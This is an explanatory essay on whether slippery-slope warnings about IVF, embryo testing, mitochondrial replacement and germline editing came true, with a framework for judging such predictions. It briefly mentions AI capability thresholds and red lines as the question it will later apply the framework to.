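# Did Slippery-Slope Predictions About Reproductive Technologies Come True? The Record, and What It Suggests for Limits on AI

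## The technologies and the warnings

A slippery-slope prediction is a claim that allowing one practice will make a later, worse practice more likely. From the late 1960s, critics made such a prediction about in vitro fertilisation (IVF), in which doctors join egg and sperm outside the body and transfer the embryo to a womb. They warned that IVF would lead by stages to parents choosing their children's traits. In this prediction, IVF is the first step, meaning the practice whose approval was in dispute, and choosing traits is the endpoint. Similar warnings followed about embryo testing, sex selection, mitochondrial replacement and gene editing. Lawmakers and regulators often responded with a barrier, meaning a rule or distinction intended to stop movement from the first step to the endpoint.

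Enough years have passed to compare the predictions with events, see which barriers held, and consider what the record implies for artificial intelligence (AI). AI raises a similar problem because companies and governments have tried to set limits on it in advance. Some have set capability thresholds, which are levels of AI ability at which a developer says it will add safeguards or stop. Others have proposed red lines, which are uses or behaviours to prohibit whatever their benefits.

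### IVF and the first two weeks of an embryo

A cycle of IVF takes most patients four to six weeks. The Human Fertilisation and Embryology Authority (HFEA), which licenses fertility treatment and embryo research in the UK, describes the usual course in its guide *In vitro fertilisation (IVF)*. The woman first takes hormones so that her ovaries produce several eggs. A doctor then collects the eggs while she is under sedation or general anaesthetic, which takes about half an hour. Laboratory staff mix the eggs with sperm or, if there are few sperm or they move poorly, inject a single sperm into each egg. Fertilisation takes about eighteen hours, according to Fertility Network UK's *Outline of a typical IVF cycle*, and the embryo starts to divide about twelve hours later. An embryologist watches the embryos for two to six days, picks the strongest and transfers it to the womb. The clinic normally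 freezes the other good embryos, because transferring two at once raises the chance of twins and the health risks that come with them.

Those extra embryos are why IVF raised questions well beyond infertility. A couple with five embryos and one transfer to make has to choose among them, and much of the later dispute is about which reasons for choosing are acceptable. Couples may also have embryos left over after treatment, and most of the embryos that researchers study come from IVF patients.

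The embryo's development in its first two weeks explains where several of the rules set their limits. By the second or third day, the embryo usually has four to eight cells. It then becomes a compact cluster, the morula, and later a hollow ball, the blastocyst. The Nuffield Council on Bioethics' *The 14-day rule for embryo research* (2025) describes the blastocyst as having an outer layer that gives rise to much of the placenta and an inner cell mass that contains the future fetus. Around day six or seven, an embryo in the body begins implantation, burrowing into the lining of the womb. At about day 14, a groove called the primitive streak appears. It establishes the embryo's symmetry and marks the start of gastrulation, when a single layer of cells becomes three, each of which forms different organs. British law forbids growing a human embryo in the laboratory beyond that point, a limit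 that goes back to the Warnock report of 1984 and the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act of 1990.

### How clinics test embryos

Preimplantation genetic testing (PGT), called preimplantation genetic diagnosis or PGD in older sources, is done between fertilisation and transfer. The clinic grows the embryos for five to seven days, takes a few cells from each, freezes the embryos and tests the cells' DNA. Synnovis' laboratory guide *Pre-implantation Genetic Testing for Monogenic Disorders (PGT-M)* puts the sample at roughly five to ten cells. They come from the outer layer, so the biopsy spares the part that becomes the fetus. Cells within the same embryo can differ genetically, so the sample may not match the rest of the embryo, which is one source of the occasional wrong result.

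Clinics can use the method to test for a single faulty gene that runs in the family, for rearranged chromosomes, or for the wrong number of chromosomes. The newest and most contested form gives each embryo a polygenic score, a number that sums the small effects of many DNA variants to predict a disease risk or a trait. The NHS Genomics Education Programme's *Preimplantation genetic testing* states that polygenic testing is not licensed in the UK because there is no scientific consensus. The HFEA decides which single-gene disorders clinics may test for, condition by condition. Its page on PGT-M, the single-gene test, gives the legal criteria as the risk of transmission and the seriousness of the symptoms.

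PGT brought fertile couples into IVF clinics. They go through hormone treatment and egg collection to avoid passing on a disease. About a third of women have a successful pregnancy after each cycle of IVF with PGT, according to the NHS programme's figures, and sometimes no embryo is suitable for transfer. These burdens limit how casually anyone can choose among embryos, although nobody designed them to, and that limit would weaken if egg supply or success rates improved.

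The early method was cruder. *Biopsy of human preimplantation embryos and sexing by DNA amplification* (1989) describes an experiment on 30 embryos. Three days after fertilisation, when each embryo had six to ten cells, researchers made a hole in its outer coat and removed one cell. They then copied a stretch of DNA specific to the Y chromosome to identify the males. Of the 30 embryos, 37 per cent became blastocysts, a normal proportion, which suggested that an embryo could lose a cell at that stage and keep developing.

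The first patients were couples at risk of having children with diseases such as haemophilia and Duchenne muscular dystrophy, which a mother can carry on an X chromosome and which typically affect boys. Often nobody knew the specific mutation, so the team at Hammersmith Hospital in London identified the sex of the embryos and transferred females. Alan Handyside, who did the laboratory work, recounted in the Progress Educational Trust's *The origins of preimplantation genetic testing* that staff had eight hours on the third day to take the cell, test it and transfer the embryo. The first medical use of embryo testing was therefore to select embryos by sex. A laboratory that could do this for a family with haemophilia could also do it for a family that wanted a girl, so a rule that separates the two cases has to depend on the parents' reasons.

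### Two kinds of DNA and two kinds of change

Nearly all of a person's genes, about 20,000, sit in the nucleus of the cell and come from both parents. Mitochondria, the structures that supply most of a cell's energy, carry a separate set of 37 genes on a ring of DNA, according to *The Maternal Magic of Mitochondria* (NIGMS, US National Institutes of Health, 2020). Sperm have mitochondria too, but the fertilised egg almost always destroys them, so children usually inherit this DNA from their mothers alone. Faults in it can cause muscle weakness, learning disabilities and disease of the heart, liver or kidneys, and a child with the most severe disease is likely to die young.

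Mitochondrial replacement makes an embryo with the parents' nuclear DNA and a donor's healthy mitochondria. The UK Department of Health's *Explanatory Memorandum* to the 2015 mitochondrial donation regulations describes two methods. In maternal spindle transfer, embryologists move the chromosomes from the mother's unfertilised egg into a donor egg whose own chromosomes they have removed. In pronuclear transfer, they fertilise the mother's egg first, then move the nuclear material of egg and sperm into a donated embryo whose own nuclear material they have removed. The donor contributes less than 1 per cent of the child's genetic material. The Department held that this fraction powers the cells and does not affect appearance or personality.

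A second distinction is between somatic and germline changes. A somatic change alters cells in a patient's body and is not passed to the patient's children. Doctors already use somatic gene editing to treat sickle cell disease and other conditions, but treated patients can still pass the original mutation to their children. A germline change, made in an egg, a sperm or an early embryo, can pass to later generations. No country allows germline editing to make a baby, and 70 have laws against it, according to an editorial in The Guardian (2026).

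Mitochondrial replacement is hard to place on either side of this line. It leaves the nuclear genes unaltered, as its supporters stressed, but a girl conceived this way will pass the donor's mitochondria to her own children, so the change is heritable. Both descriptions are accurate, and whether a barrier against "germline change" covers the technique depends on which one a legislature adopts.

### Four first steps

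- 1978: Louise Brown's birth in England on 25 July made her the first baby conceived by IVF. The scientist Robert Edwards and the gynaecologist Patrick Steptoe had worked towards it for more than a decade.
- 1990: The first births after embryo testing took place at Hammersmith Hospital, where, as Handyside recalled in the Progress Educational Trust's *Celebrating 20 years of preimplantation genetic diagnosis*, the babies were twin girls.
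- 2015: The UK Parliament approved mitochondrial donation in February, and *The Human Fertilisation and Embryology (Mitochondrial Donation) Regulations 2015* came into force on 29 October. A decade later the HFEA (2025) commented on the news of eight births.
- 2018: The Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose embryos he had edited. He had worked in secret, and China imprisoned him, as Michigan Public's *The quest to create gene-edited babies gets a reboot* (2025) recounts.

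Law and practice were related differently at each of these dates. Britain had no binding law on embryo research in 1978. In 1990 the Hammersmith team published its first pregnancies less than a week before a Commons debate on the bill that became the 1990 Act. Parliament passed the Act that November, and it permitted embryo testing. British clinics could not offer mitochondrial donation until Parliament had voted to allow it. The 2018 births had no such approval. At least one of these four steps therefore does not fit the usual picture of a slippery slope as a series of permissions, each easier to grant than the last.

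Embryo editing has continued in the laboratory since then. In 2026, US scientists reported editing embryos with a more precise technique and had no plan to start a pregnancy, according to Scientific American's *Report of gene-edited human embryos sparks worries about the technology's future uses*.

Most of the evidence comes from the UK and the US, which regulate reproductive technologies very differently. In the UK, the HFEA licenses fertility clinics and embryo research nationally under the 1990 Act. The US relies on state law, professional guidance and limits on federal money, including funding riders. These are clauses in budget laws that forbid spending on a stated activity, and Congress must renew them each year.

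### Who made the predictions

Forecasts of laboratory reproduction predate the laboratory work. In 1923 the British biologist J. B. S. Haldane imagined that by 1968 France would be producing 60,000 babies a year outside the womb. Aldous Huxley based the dystopia of *Brave New World* (1932) on the same idea. Science News' *What 20th century science fiction got right and wrong* notes that Huxley reconsidered in 1958 and concluded that humans would keep "breeding at random" for a long time. Louise Brown, the first baby conceived through IVF, was born twenty years later. Haldane had expected far too much of the artificial womb, while Huxley, by 1958, seems to have given little thought to the smaller change of conceiving an embryo in a dish and carrying it in a normal pregnancy.

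The warnings that shaped policy came from several groups. Paul Ramsey, a theologian at Princeton, told American television viewers a week before Louise Brown's birth that IVF was a step towards manufacturing children. Physicians had objected as early as 1970, and in archive footage shown in a film by the US documentary producer Retro Report, a newsreader describes doctors' fears of mass-produced babies. Some scientists worried that handling eggs and embryos would damage the chromosomes and harm the child. One MP invoked Hitler's master race in 1978, and another invoked the Auschwitz doctor Josef Mengele in 1990. Feminist writers feared that clinics would experiment on women and that parents would use sex selection against girls. Disability advocates argued that screening out a condition would lower the standing of people who live with it.

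These groups made different predictions, and not all of them wanted a ban. Marcy Darnovsky, who runs the Center for Genetics and Society, a US campaign group, told Retro Report that society is on a slippery slope. She added that this is no reason to give up everything along the way, as long as there are brakes and stopping points.

Supporters of the technologies also made predictions, which deserve the same scrutiny. Some predicted the next step and welcomed it. In 1968 Edwards and his colleague Richard Gardner showed that they could tell the sex of a rabbit embryo from a few of its cells, and speculated that doctors might one day use the approach in humans to avoid inherited disease. Jeffrey Steinberg, a US fertility doctor who markets sex selection, said he had predicted decades earlier that parents would choose eye colour. He also said his clinic could now offer this, which many scientists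 doubt.

More often, supporters predicted that limits would hold, though for different reasons. Handyside has argued that parents in general take a very sensible attitude to embryo testing, which is a forecast about demand. Paula Amato, who co-authored a 2017 paper on editing human embryos, called fears of enhancement largely overblown because nobody knew, "at least at this point in time", which genes produce intelligence or athletic ability. A limit that depends on missing knowledge can lapse without anyone deciding to remove it.

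Robin Marantz Henig, a journalist who wrote a history of early IVF, gives a third reason in *IVF* (2025), a Distillations podcast interview. She regards the slippery slope as a fallacy because people who are paying attention can stop partway down. But she concedes that people sometimes fail to imagine where a technique leads until someone has perfected it. Despite the word "fallacy", she agrees with Darnovsky that stopping is possible but depends on somebody acting in time. Her account of the US gives some reason to doubt that somebody will. Federal agencies did not fund IVF research, patients paid for it instead, and the field never came under the oversight that comes with federal grants.

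## How slippery-slope arguments work and how to score them

Henig's word "fallacy" fits some slippery-slope arguments better than others, because the term "slippery slope" covers two different claims. The logical version is the claim that no principled difference separates the first step from the endpoint, so anyone who accepts one must accept the other. The causal version is a forecast that taking the first step will change what people later do. *Slippery Slope Arguments*, a review article in the journal Philosophy Compass, treats this distinction as central and notes that many real arguments mix the two. A philosopher can test the logical version by comparing the first step with the endpoint, but whether the causal version is right depends on what voters, courts, clinics and parents go on to do.

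### When no line seems to separate two practices

Wibren van der Burg, a Dutch legal philosopher, described two forms of the logical version. In one, the critic argues that two practices are alike in every morally relevant respect. David King, a British campaigner against human genetic engineering, came close to this when he opposed mitochondrial replacement. He argued that once society had crossed the line against making genetically altered babies, "it becomes very difficult to then stop" before designer babies. A commentary from the Progress Educational Trust replied that the two could be separated by the principle that genetic modification is permissible only to prevent illness. British law already limits embryo testing in a similar way, mostly to purposes connected with the child's health or the chance of a live birth. The principle counters the claim that no line exists, but Parliament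 might not keep to it, and King's word "difficult" suggests that this was part of his worry.

Van der Burg's other form of the argument proceeds by small steps. If research on a 14-day embryo is acceptable, one more day cannot make it wrong, and repeating that step day by day means research on a newborn must be acceptable too. Philosophers call this the sorites, or paradox of the heap, and widely reject it as an argument about ethics. A blurred boundary between two categories does not make them the same. A speed limit of 28 or 32 miles per hour might save as many lives as one of 30, but it does not follow that any limit would.

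Hinton (2020) argues in *Slippery Slopes Revisited* that only the logical version should have its own name, since a causal forecast is an ordinary argument from bad consequences. That classification may be right, but the causal forecasts matter more here because they are the ones events can confirm or refute.

Logical resemblance still plays a part in the forecasts, because people act on it. *Slippery Slope Arguments* cites van der Burg and the legal scholar Frederick Schauer on how this happens in court. Judges treat a new case like an earlier one, their decision becomes a precedent, and after several rounds the law has moved further than the first judges intended. The British philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated a similar process with Han van Meegeren's forged Vermeers, an example he borrowed from Nelson Goodman. Experts compared each new forgery with accepted Vermeers that included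 van Meegeren's earlier fakes, so they accepted worse and worse ones. The fakes' poor quality became obvious only when someone compared the latest of them with genuine Vermeers alone.

### How a first step can make a later one likelier

In *The Mechanisms of the Slippery Slope*, the law professor Eugene Volokh (2003) explained in detail how one decision can lead to another. In his definition, other people make the later decision. A supporter of embryo testing may see a clear line between testing for a fatal disease and testing for height, but the line will hold only if later voters, judges and legislators draw it in the same place.

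The first step can make the endpoint cheaper to reach. Volokh's example is a town deciding whether to install street cameras. Suppose 20 per cent of voters want no cameras, 20 per cent want cameras without face recognition, and 60 per cent want cameras with it, but 30 per cent of each pro-camera group think the equipment costs too much. Cameras with face recognition would win only 42 per cent of the vote (0.7 × 60), while plain cameras would win 56 per cent (0.7 × 80) and pass. Once the town has paid for the cameras, the objection to the cost disappears, and face recognition passes with 60 per cent even though nobody has changed their mind about surveillance. IVF lowers the cost of embryo testing in the same way, because a couple already having IVF for infertility only has to add a biopsy and a fee.

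A first step can also change attitudes. Most people lack the time to work out a view on every policy, and Volokh argues that they often take the law as evidence of what is right. Someone who knows nothing about the drug peyote may reasonably suppose that it is dangerous because Congress banned it. Volokh expects this effect to be larger where few people already hold strong views, the public trusts the legal system, and the question seems to need expertise. The sociologist John Evans (2020) argues in *The Human Gene Editing Debate* that when doctors first modified patients' genes in the 1990s to treat severe disease, they made the idea of a genetically modified person more normal, which made the next step easier to propose. An industry professional interviewed for *Dynamics of reproductive genetic technologies* denied that germline editing was a slippery slope and called it "just further development",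 like choosing a car over a bicycle. The remark illustrates the attitude that critics worry about, although one interview cannot show how common it is.

The range of options also affects attitudes. Volokh cites an experiment in which half the participants judged a mid-range camera a better deal than a cheap one. When the researchers added an expensive model, people preferred the mid-range camera to the cheap one by more than two and a half to one. Similarly, a proposal that once looked extreme can look moderate after the law has moved and someone has proposed something bolder.

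Precedent works because people want to treat like cases alike. Some people would prefer to allow neither of two practices, but would rather allow both than only one. Volokh shows that a fairly small group with these preferences can move a legislature from allowing one practice to allowing both. The HFEA approves embryo tests condition by condition, so a family whose condition is not on the list can point to one that is and ask what the difference is. The regulator may be able to explain the difference well, but it needs a new explanation for each family.

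Some changes are too small for most people to notice or think worth fighting. Voters save their attention for large reforms, journalists lose interest after several steps, and opponents do not want to look petty. *A 14-day limit for bioethics* describes a prediction about embryo research that fits this pattern. Critics feared that once people were used to research on very early embryos, they would permit it on older embryos, then on fetuses, and finally on babies. The paper adds that philosophers widely criticise the argument for lacking empirical evidence.

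Finally, a first step can shift political power. Volokh's *Types of Political Power Slippery Slopes* describes the simplest case, which is a change in who can vote. Another is a change in the size of an interest group. If gun registration discouraged people from buying guns, there would be fewer gun owners to vote against confiscation. Similarly, if embryo testing reduced the number of people born with a condition, there could be fewer affected people and families to campaign for their interests. Power can also shift towards a technology's supporters, as IVF creates clinics, companies and parents with reasons to defend it.

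Volokh does not think that all these routes apply in every case. Of six ways in which gun registration might lead to confiscation, he found only two fairly plausible, and both concerned costs. He also says that a first step can make the endpoint less likely. Anyone who predicts a slide therefore has to name the route. He adds that if people reject a useful first step because they fear the endpoint, a credible barrier against the endpoint can win them over. According to *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule*, supporters of embryo research used the 14-day limit this way, often citing it as a safety net when critics raised the slippery slope.

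### Experiments on stretching a category

Most of this is reasoning about how people are likely to behave. Corner, Hahn and Oaksford tested parts of it in two experiments, each with 60 psychology students at Cardiff University (*The Slippery Slope Argument*, 2006).

In the first experiment, each student read four short slippery-slope arguments, on subjects ranging from voluntary euthanasia to postal deliveries at houses with vicious dogs. The researchers varied how probable the bad outcome seemed and how bad it was. Students found the arguments more convincing when the outcome was more probable and when it was worse, rather than dismissing them all as fallacies or accepting them all.

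The second experiment tested whether admitting one case to a category widens the category. Students read about an invented dispute in Finland over which areas deserved protection for their natural beauty, a status that depended on having an unusually high number of large animal species. Areas with 224 and 259 species had qualified, while areas with 114 and 149 had not. The researchers told one group that an area with 194 species had also qualified, and another group that an area with 218 had. The students then classified an area with 179 species.

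Of the 15 students who had heard of the area with 194 species, 11 said that the new area qualified, but none of the 15 who had heard of the area with 218 species did. The answers differed because the new area's 179 species were 15 short of 194 and 30 above the best of the rejected areas, so it looked more like a success. When the comparison was with 218, the shortfall grew to 39, which is more than 30, so the new area looked more like a failure.

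Two further groups of 15 read the same figures as part of a slippery-slope argument, in which a housing association warned that protecting the borderline area would lead to protection for the area with 179 species. Students rated the warning at 4 on average when the borderline area had 194 species and 2.6 when it had 218. The argument was more persuasive in the first condition, where the other groups' answers showed that people did stretch the category. *The psychological mechanism of the slippery slope argument* (Corner, Hahn and Oaksford, 2011) reports later experiments in which putting similar items in one category again made the arguments stronger.

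These results support a fairly weak version of one link in the causal chain. The groups were small, and the students had nothing at stake. Species counts also put every area on a single scale, whereas nobody can measure how far deafness is from a fatal disease. *Slippery Slope Arguments* makes this objection but still regards the result as suggestive for moral decisions. Other evidence is scarce. *And the next thing you know* (Anderson et al., 2025) found only a few lines of experimental research on the psychology of slippery-slope thinking.

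The philosopher David Enoch doubted that people can tell good slippery-slope arguments from bad ones, and warned in 2001 that using the good ones would lead people to use the bad ones too. *Evaluating the Meta-Slope* (Corner and Hahn, 2007) examined his warning, which is itself a slippery-slope prediction. The first Cardiff experiment counts against Enoch, since the students did tell the two apart. However, the researchers had given them reasons to think an outcome likely or unlikely. Critics of IVF in the 1970s had to judge likelihood for themselves, and the experiment did not test whether anyone can do that accurately.

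### What makes a slope slippery and a barrier strong

Evans applies the idea of a slope to the ethical debate about changing human genes. In his account, the top is treatment of a disease in an existing patient, which almost everyone accepts. The bottom is a society in which parents or the state select people's genes and inequality becomes hereditary. He names two features that make the slope slippery.

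Continuity vagueness arises when the difference between acceptable and unacceptable is a matter of degree. If doctors may help a patient to die when the chance of surviving the year is 10 per cent, it is hard to explain why they may not when it is 11 per cent. Similarity vagueness arises when the differences between two cases don't matter morally. A predisposition to heart disease and a predisposition to breast cancer affect the body differently, but nobody would think this justifies treating one and not the other. Evans adds that which cases count as similar depends on the values a debate appeals to. If the purpose of changing genes is to relieve suffering, for example, sickle cell disease and adult heart disease are similar.

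A strong barrier separates things that are clearly different, with no series of intermediates between them. Evans's image is of apples above the barrier and ballpoint pens below. The line between somatic and germline changes seemed to be this kind of barrier, because it separated changes to an individual from changes to the species. People in the debate must also hold values that lead them to approve of what lies above the barrier and condemn what lies below. A barrier that rests on safety alone will weaken as the technique becomes safer. Evans distinguishes barriers from speed bumps, which are conditions that researchers must meet before they go further. People who want a barrier tend to ask for a ban, while those who want a speed bump tend to ask for a moratorium.

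Evans (2021), in *Setting ethical limits on human gene editing*, concluded that the line between somatic and germline changes had weakened until it was ineffective, and that most of the possible replacements were not strong enough. Ricks (2021), in *Are we ready*, quotes passages in which Evans noted that scientific groups had mostly defended the line on grounds of safety.

Evans's evidence comes mainly from arguments made by academics, particularly bioethicists. He believes their debates are especially slippery because their profession rewards consistency. Legislatures are under less pressure to be consistent and may keep a law that philosophers have stopped defending, as the many national laws against germline editing show. Britain's 14-day limit also fits his theory poorly. It ought to be weak because it marks a point in continuous development, yet it has been law since 1990. Evans accepts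 that such durable compromises occur. But his account of barriers underrates how easy a numerical limit can be to understand and enforce, even when the number is somewhat arbitrary.

### The arithmetic of a chain

Most slippery-slope predictions involve several steps. Suppose there are five, each with a probability of 0.8, and that taking one doesn't change the chance of taking another. The probability of all five is 0.8 to the fifth power, or about 0.33, so the endpoint is unlikely even though each step is likely. If each step has a probability of 0.95, the probability of reaching the endpoint is about 0.77. People who differ only slightly about each step can therefore disagree a great deal about the endpoint.

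Steps in politics and medicine are seldom independent. Suppose there is a 0.8 chance that public opinion will become permissive. If it does, each step has a probability of 0.95, and if it does not, each has a probability of only 0.2. Any single step still has a probability of 0.8:

(0.8 × 0.95) + (0.2 × 0.2) = 0.80

But the probability of all five is now almost twice as high as before:

(0.8 × 0.95⁵) + (0.2 × 0.2⁵) = 0.62

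If one cause settled all five steps together, the probability of all five would be 0.8. But an early step may instead provoke a backlash that makes the later ones less likely, which could bring the probability below 0.33. Volokh's mechanisms are all reasons to expect the kind of dependence that raises the probability. A critic who has shown that one of them is at work has answered the objection that long chains of events are improbable.

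A slippery-slope argument succeeds only if the first step makes the endpoint more likely, however likely the endpoint is. If the endpoint's probability is 0.33 when a country permits IVF and 0.30 when it does not, permitting IVF adds only 0.03. If the probabilities are 0.10 and 0.01, the endpoint is much less likely, but permitting IVF adds 0.09, three times as much. A forecast that gives only the endpoint's probability omits this increase, which is what matters for the decision.

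A slippery-slope argument has to show that one step makes the next more likely, which is the test *The Camel's Nose Is in the Tent* uses. The Progress Educational Trust commentary sets the standard too high by testing whether the first step will "inevitably" lead to the later one. How much more likely the later step must become depends on what is at stake. Corner and colleagues point out that decision theory can justify avoiding an outcome that is improbable but catastrophic. For the argument to succeed, the increase in probability, multiplied by the harm, has to outweigh the good that the first step would do, including the children whom infertile couples would otherwise not have.

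### Five questions for each prediction

The same requirements provide a way to score predictions after the event. Each prediction faces five questions.

1. Was the endpoint specific? "Designer babies" may mean children edited for intelligence or embryos screened for a fatal disease. A prediction that covers both will come true too easily.
2. Did the endpoint happen? A few cases in one country do not amount to a general practice, so the answer has to include the scale.
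3. Did the first step cause it? The endpoint may have arrived by another route, or may have followed the first step without depending on it.
4. Was it as harmful as predicted? The practice may have arrived without the damage that critics expected.
5. If it did not happen, was it blocked, unwanted or infeasible? A practice is blocked if people want it and could have it but for a rule, unwanted if it is available and few people choose it, and infeasible if nobody can yet do it.

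Causation is usually the hardest to establish. Nobody can rerun history without IVF, so the evidence has to come from comparing countries, from the order of events, or from records in which people who took a later step explain what made it possible. A change in a limit does not prove that an earlier step caused it. *How and Why to Replace the 14-Day Rule* argues that a limit can be movable without the slope being slippery, and legislators may change a rule because they have learned something new. *Is selecting better than modifying*, which compares germline editing with embryo testing, lists three things a critic would have to show in advance: that the endpoint is scientifically possible, that something is driving people towards it, and that regulation cannot stop them.

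The three kinds of failure in the last question have different implications. When a rule blocked the endpoint, the critics may have been right about the pressure, and their warning may have helped to produce the rule. Volokh suggests that awareness of a slope can prevent the slide. Scoring such a prediction as simply false would penalise critics because people listened to them. When few people wanted the endpoint, the critics misjudged what people wanted. When the endpoint was infeasible, the prediction could still come true. Evans, for example, concluded soon after publishing a book on the subject in 2002 that the most controversial genetic changes would always be impossible, and he moved on to other work. Within about ten years, scientists had developed the gene-editing technique CRISPR.

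### Who judges the endpoint?

The question about harm, unlike the others, depends on values that may shift after society takes the first step. If they shift and society approves of the endpoint when it gets there, people will say that the critics were wrong, but they will be using the values that the critics expected them to acquire. They resemble the experts who judged each van Meegeren forgery by comparing it with his earlier forgeries. Corner and colleagues define a slippery-slope argument partly as a warning that people may come to see a bad outcome as good.

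*Slippery Slope Arguments* recounts an objection to such warnings from the philosopher Govert den Hartogh. If people can see today that the first step is acceptable and the endpoint is not, why should they expect to lose that ability? He suspected that critics who find the warning plausible already object to the first step. The review's discussion of the experiments strengthens his point, because similarity between the first step and the endpoint makes a slide more believable but also makes someone who condemns the endpoint more likely to condemn the first step. A critic who condemns both should publicly object to the first step itself. Den Hartogh's objection is less effective against a critic who trusts his own judgement but fears that of his successors, who will have grown up with the first step.

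A second reply is that values can also change for the better. Smoking bans spread gradually from one place to the next, and many people who now support them would once have thought them excessive. A shift in opinion after a first step therefore does not show whether people's values were corrupted or people learned something.

The most practical response is to compare the endpoint with a standard from before the process began, which is how the forgeries were exposed. Many critics predicted harms that researchers can count and that do not depend on later opinion, such as damage to children's health or a shortage of girls. Where a critic predicted a moral harm, such as treating children as products, the fair course is to give one verdict by the standard stated at the time and another by today's standards, and to say where they differ. Later approval does not refute a moral warning, but critics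 cannot treat it as proof of corruption either, because then no outcome could count against their prediction.

### Were the warnings forecasts at all?

Some scholars would object to scoring these warnings. In his philosophy dissertation, *Lessons for the Future*, Schick (2014) criticises what he calls speculative bioethics, the large literature on technologies that do not yet exist. He notes that few of these technologies have reached the point of raising the ethical questions that the literature discusses. He separates a regulatory mode of bioethics, which advises on rules, from a prophetic mode, which uses imagined futures to criticise the present, and he places speculation in the prophetic mode. He argues that ethicists should examine expectations about the future, which already influence research and public debate, rather than analyse an imagined future as if it were on its way.

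Evans defends speculation because he thinks it unwise to bet against human ingenuity. He also argues that a society that states its limits early clarifies its values and lets scientists plan their work. The two positions conflict less than they appear to, because they concern different uses of a warning. *Brave New World* can be a good criticism of the 1930s even if no one ever grows babies in bottles. But when a critic cites the same future as a reason to ban IVF, his argument depends on how likely that future is, so it is fair to check whether the forecast came true.

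Choosing which forecasts to check introduces bias, because people remember the vivid ones, and vividness has little to do with accuracy. In the Hastings Center's *Why Is Ethics Too Often Playing Catch Up* (2013), Daniel Callahan, who co-founded the bioethics institute, described several kinds of cases. Ethicists discussed genetic engineering and prenatal testing long before either reached the clinic. In the 1970s, scientists briefly halted their own research on recombinant DNA, which combines genetic material from different organisms, because they worried about its dangers, but no hazard emerged. Edwards and Steptoe met such strong criticism in the 1960s that, by Callahan's account, they stopped discussing or publishing their IVF work, so the outside world learned nothing of the failures along the way.

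Supporters of a technology tend to remember the warnings that now look foolish, and opponents remember the ones that came true. Both sides tend to forget duller predictions, such as those about costs or record-keeping. Hearings, reports and articles from the time reduce this bias because they record what people said before anyone knew the outcome. They do not remove it, because the famous documents are also the easiest to find. A percentage of predictions that came true would therefore mean little. It is more useful to ask why a particular prediction succeeded or failed, and whether the same cause applies in other cases.

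## What IVF was predicted to do to children and families

IVF has the longest record for checking slippery-slope predictions about reproductive technologies. Critics published their warnings before the first IVF child was born, and clinics have now used IVF for almost fifty years.

Leon Kass, a physician and biochemist who later chaired President George W. Bush's bioethics council, made the most detailed case against IVF. His first article appeared in the New England Journal of Medicine in November 1971, and the Congressional Research Service's *Genetic Engineering* (1972) reprints it. He later wrote a longer paper for the Ethics Advisory Board, which advised the US Department of Health, Education and Welfare (HEW) on whether to pay for IVF research. That paper is in the appendix to the board's *HEW Support of Research Involving Human In Vitro Fertilization and Embryo Transfer* (1979). Paul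 Ramsey attacked IVF in the Journal of the American Medical Association in 1972 and later testified to the board. James Watson, who shared the discovery of DNA's structure, campaigned against IVF from 1971. The newspaper columnist Ellen Goodman was more hopeful, and argued in January 1980 that the US should let IVF go ahead.

### Damage to the children

Kass's main objection in 1971 was that nobody knew how IVF might harm a child. Adults can accept an unknown risk for themselves, and parents can accept one for a sick child who may benefit. IVF fits neither case, because before the procedure there is no child to treat. Kass wrote that one cannot "ethically choose for him the unknown hazards that he must face" and at the same time choose to give him life. He asked doctors to wait until they had shown that IVF was safe, and he regarded the birth of healthy monkeys through IVF as the minimum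 evidence.

Some of the journal's readers objected to this. *From Natural Fertilization to Bokanovskikication*, a letter whose title refers to the mass production of embryos in *Brave New World*, began "Shades of Naziism". It also disputed Kass's statement that most genetic tests would damage an embryo. The letter thus defended the first step, IVF, by appealing to the prospect of the next step, embryo testing.

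By 1979 Kass had softened his position. He now thought it enough for the risk to match that of ordinary conception, though he doubted that anyone had yet shown this. Ramsey still held that IVF should never be allowed in the US. *On In Vitro Fertilization*, his testimony, which Americans United for Life has republished, cites the possibility of a damaged child as one of his reasons.

The worst fears proved wrong. Henig (2003), in *Pandora's Baby*, recalled that people had expected a freak, and reported that most of the first million IVF children were perfectly healthy. Louise Brown has children of her own. The clearest harm came from transferring several embryos at once, which clinics often did to improve the odds of a birth. *Investigating the Association of Assisted Reproduction Techniques and Adverse Perinatal Outcomes* reports a sixfold higher risk of prematurity and severe complications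 in the resulting multiple pregnancies. That harm was avoidable, and twin and multiple births have become less common, according to international figures in MyJoyOnline's *At least 8 million IVF babies born in 40 years since historic first*.

Birth defects are harder to assess, because infertile parents differ from other parents. Davies and colleagues (2012), in the New England Journal of Medicine, linked the records of about 309,000 births in South Australia, including 6,163 after assisted conception. They found birth defects in 8.3 per cent of the assisted births and 5.8 per cent of the others. After they adjusted for the mother's age and other differences, they could not distinguish the excess for standard IVF from chance. For the method that injects a single sperm into the egg, the odds remained about 1.6 times as high, although the fathers' own infertility may explain some of that. Women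 with a history of infertility who conceived without treatment were also more likely to have babies with defects, so part of the excess comes from infertility itself.

These results support the decision to proceed more than the reasoning behind it, because Edwards and Steptoe did not have such data in 1978. The first IVF monkey was born in 1983, so a doctor who respected Kass's condition would have waited at least five more years. Waiting would have protected children from a danger that turned out to be small, but infertile couples would have gone without IVF in the meantime.

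### Marriage, lineage and the question of who the parents are

Kass thought in 1979 that IVF had affirmed family ties by giving Louise Brown's parents, a married couple, a child of their own. But he worried that it also allowed one woman to supply the egg and another to carry the pregnancy. He expected demand for such arrangements to exceed demand from couples using their own eggs and sperm. He thought this would create confusion about who a child's parents were, and he considered clear parentage the foundation of family life. Ramsey went further and called IVF an immediate assault on marriage and the family.

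Kass misjudged the demand for donor eggs, which are used in only a minority of IVF cycles. IVF also probably did not cause the changes in marriage. Kass noted that divorce, remarriage and births outside marriage were already increasing, and there were far too few IVF children to have caused these trends.

Research on the families has been mostly reassuring, including for the arrangements that troubled Kass most. Susan Golombok's team at Cambridge followed 65 British families formed through egg donation, sperm donation or surrogacy, along with 52 families who had conceived without help. In 2023, when the children were 20, the team reported that the two groups did not differ in the quality of family relationships or in psychological wellbeing. The sample was small, and families who agree to two decades of interviews may be unusually stable.

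One of the group's findings supports part of Kass's case. Children who had learned of their origins before age seven had less troubled relationships with their mothers. Kass had pointed out that adopted children were pressing for information about their biological parents, and he correctly expected origins to matter to the children of donors too. While keeping donation legal, Britain ended anonymity for new donors in 2005 and Colorado banned anonymous egg and sperm donation in 2022, as The New Atlantis notes.

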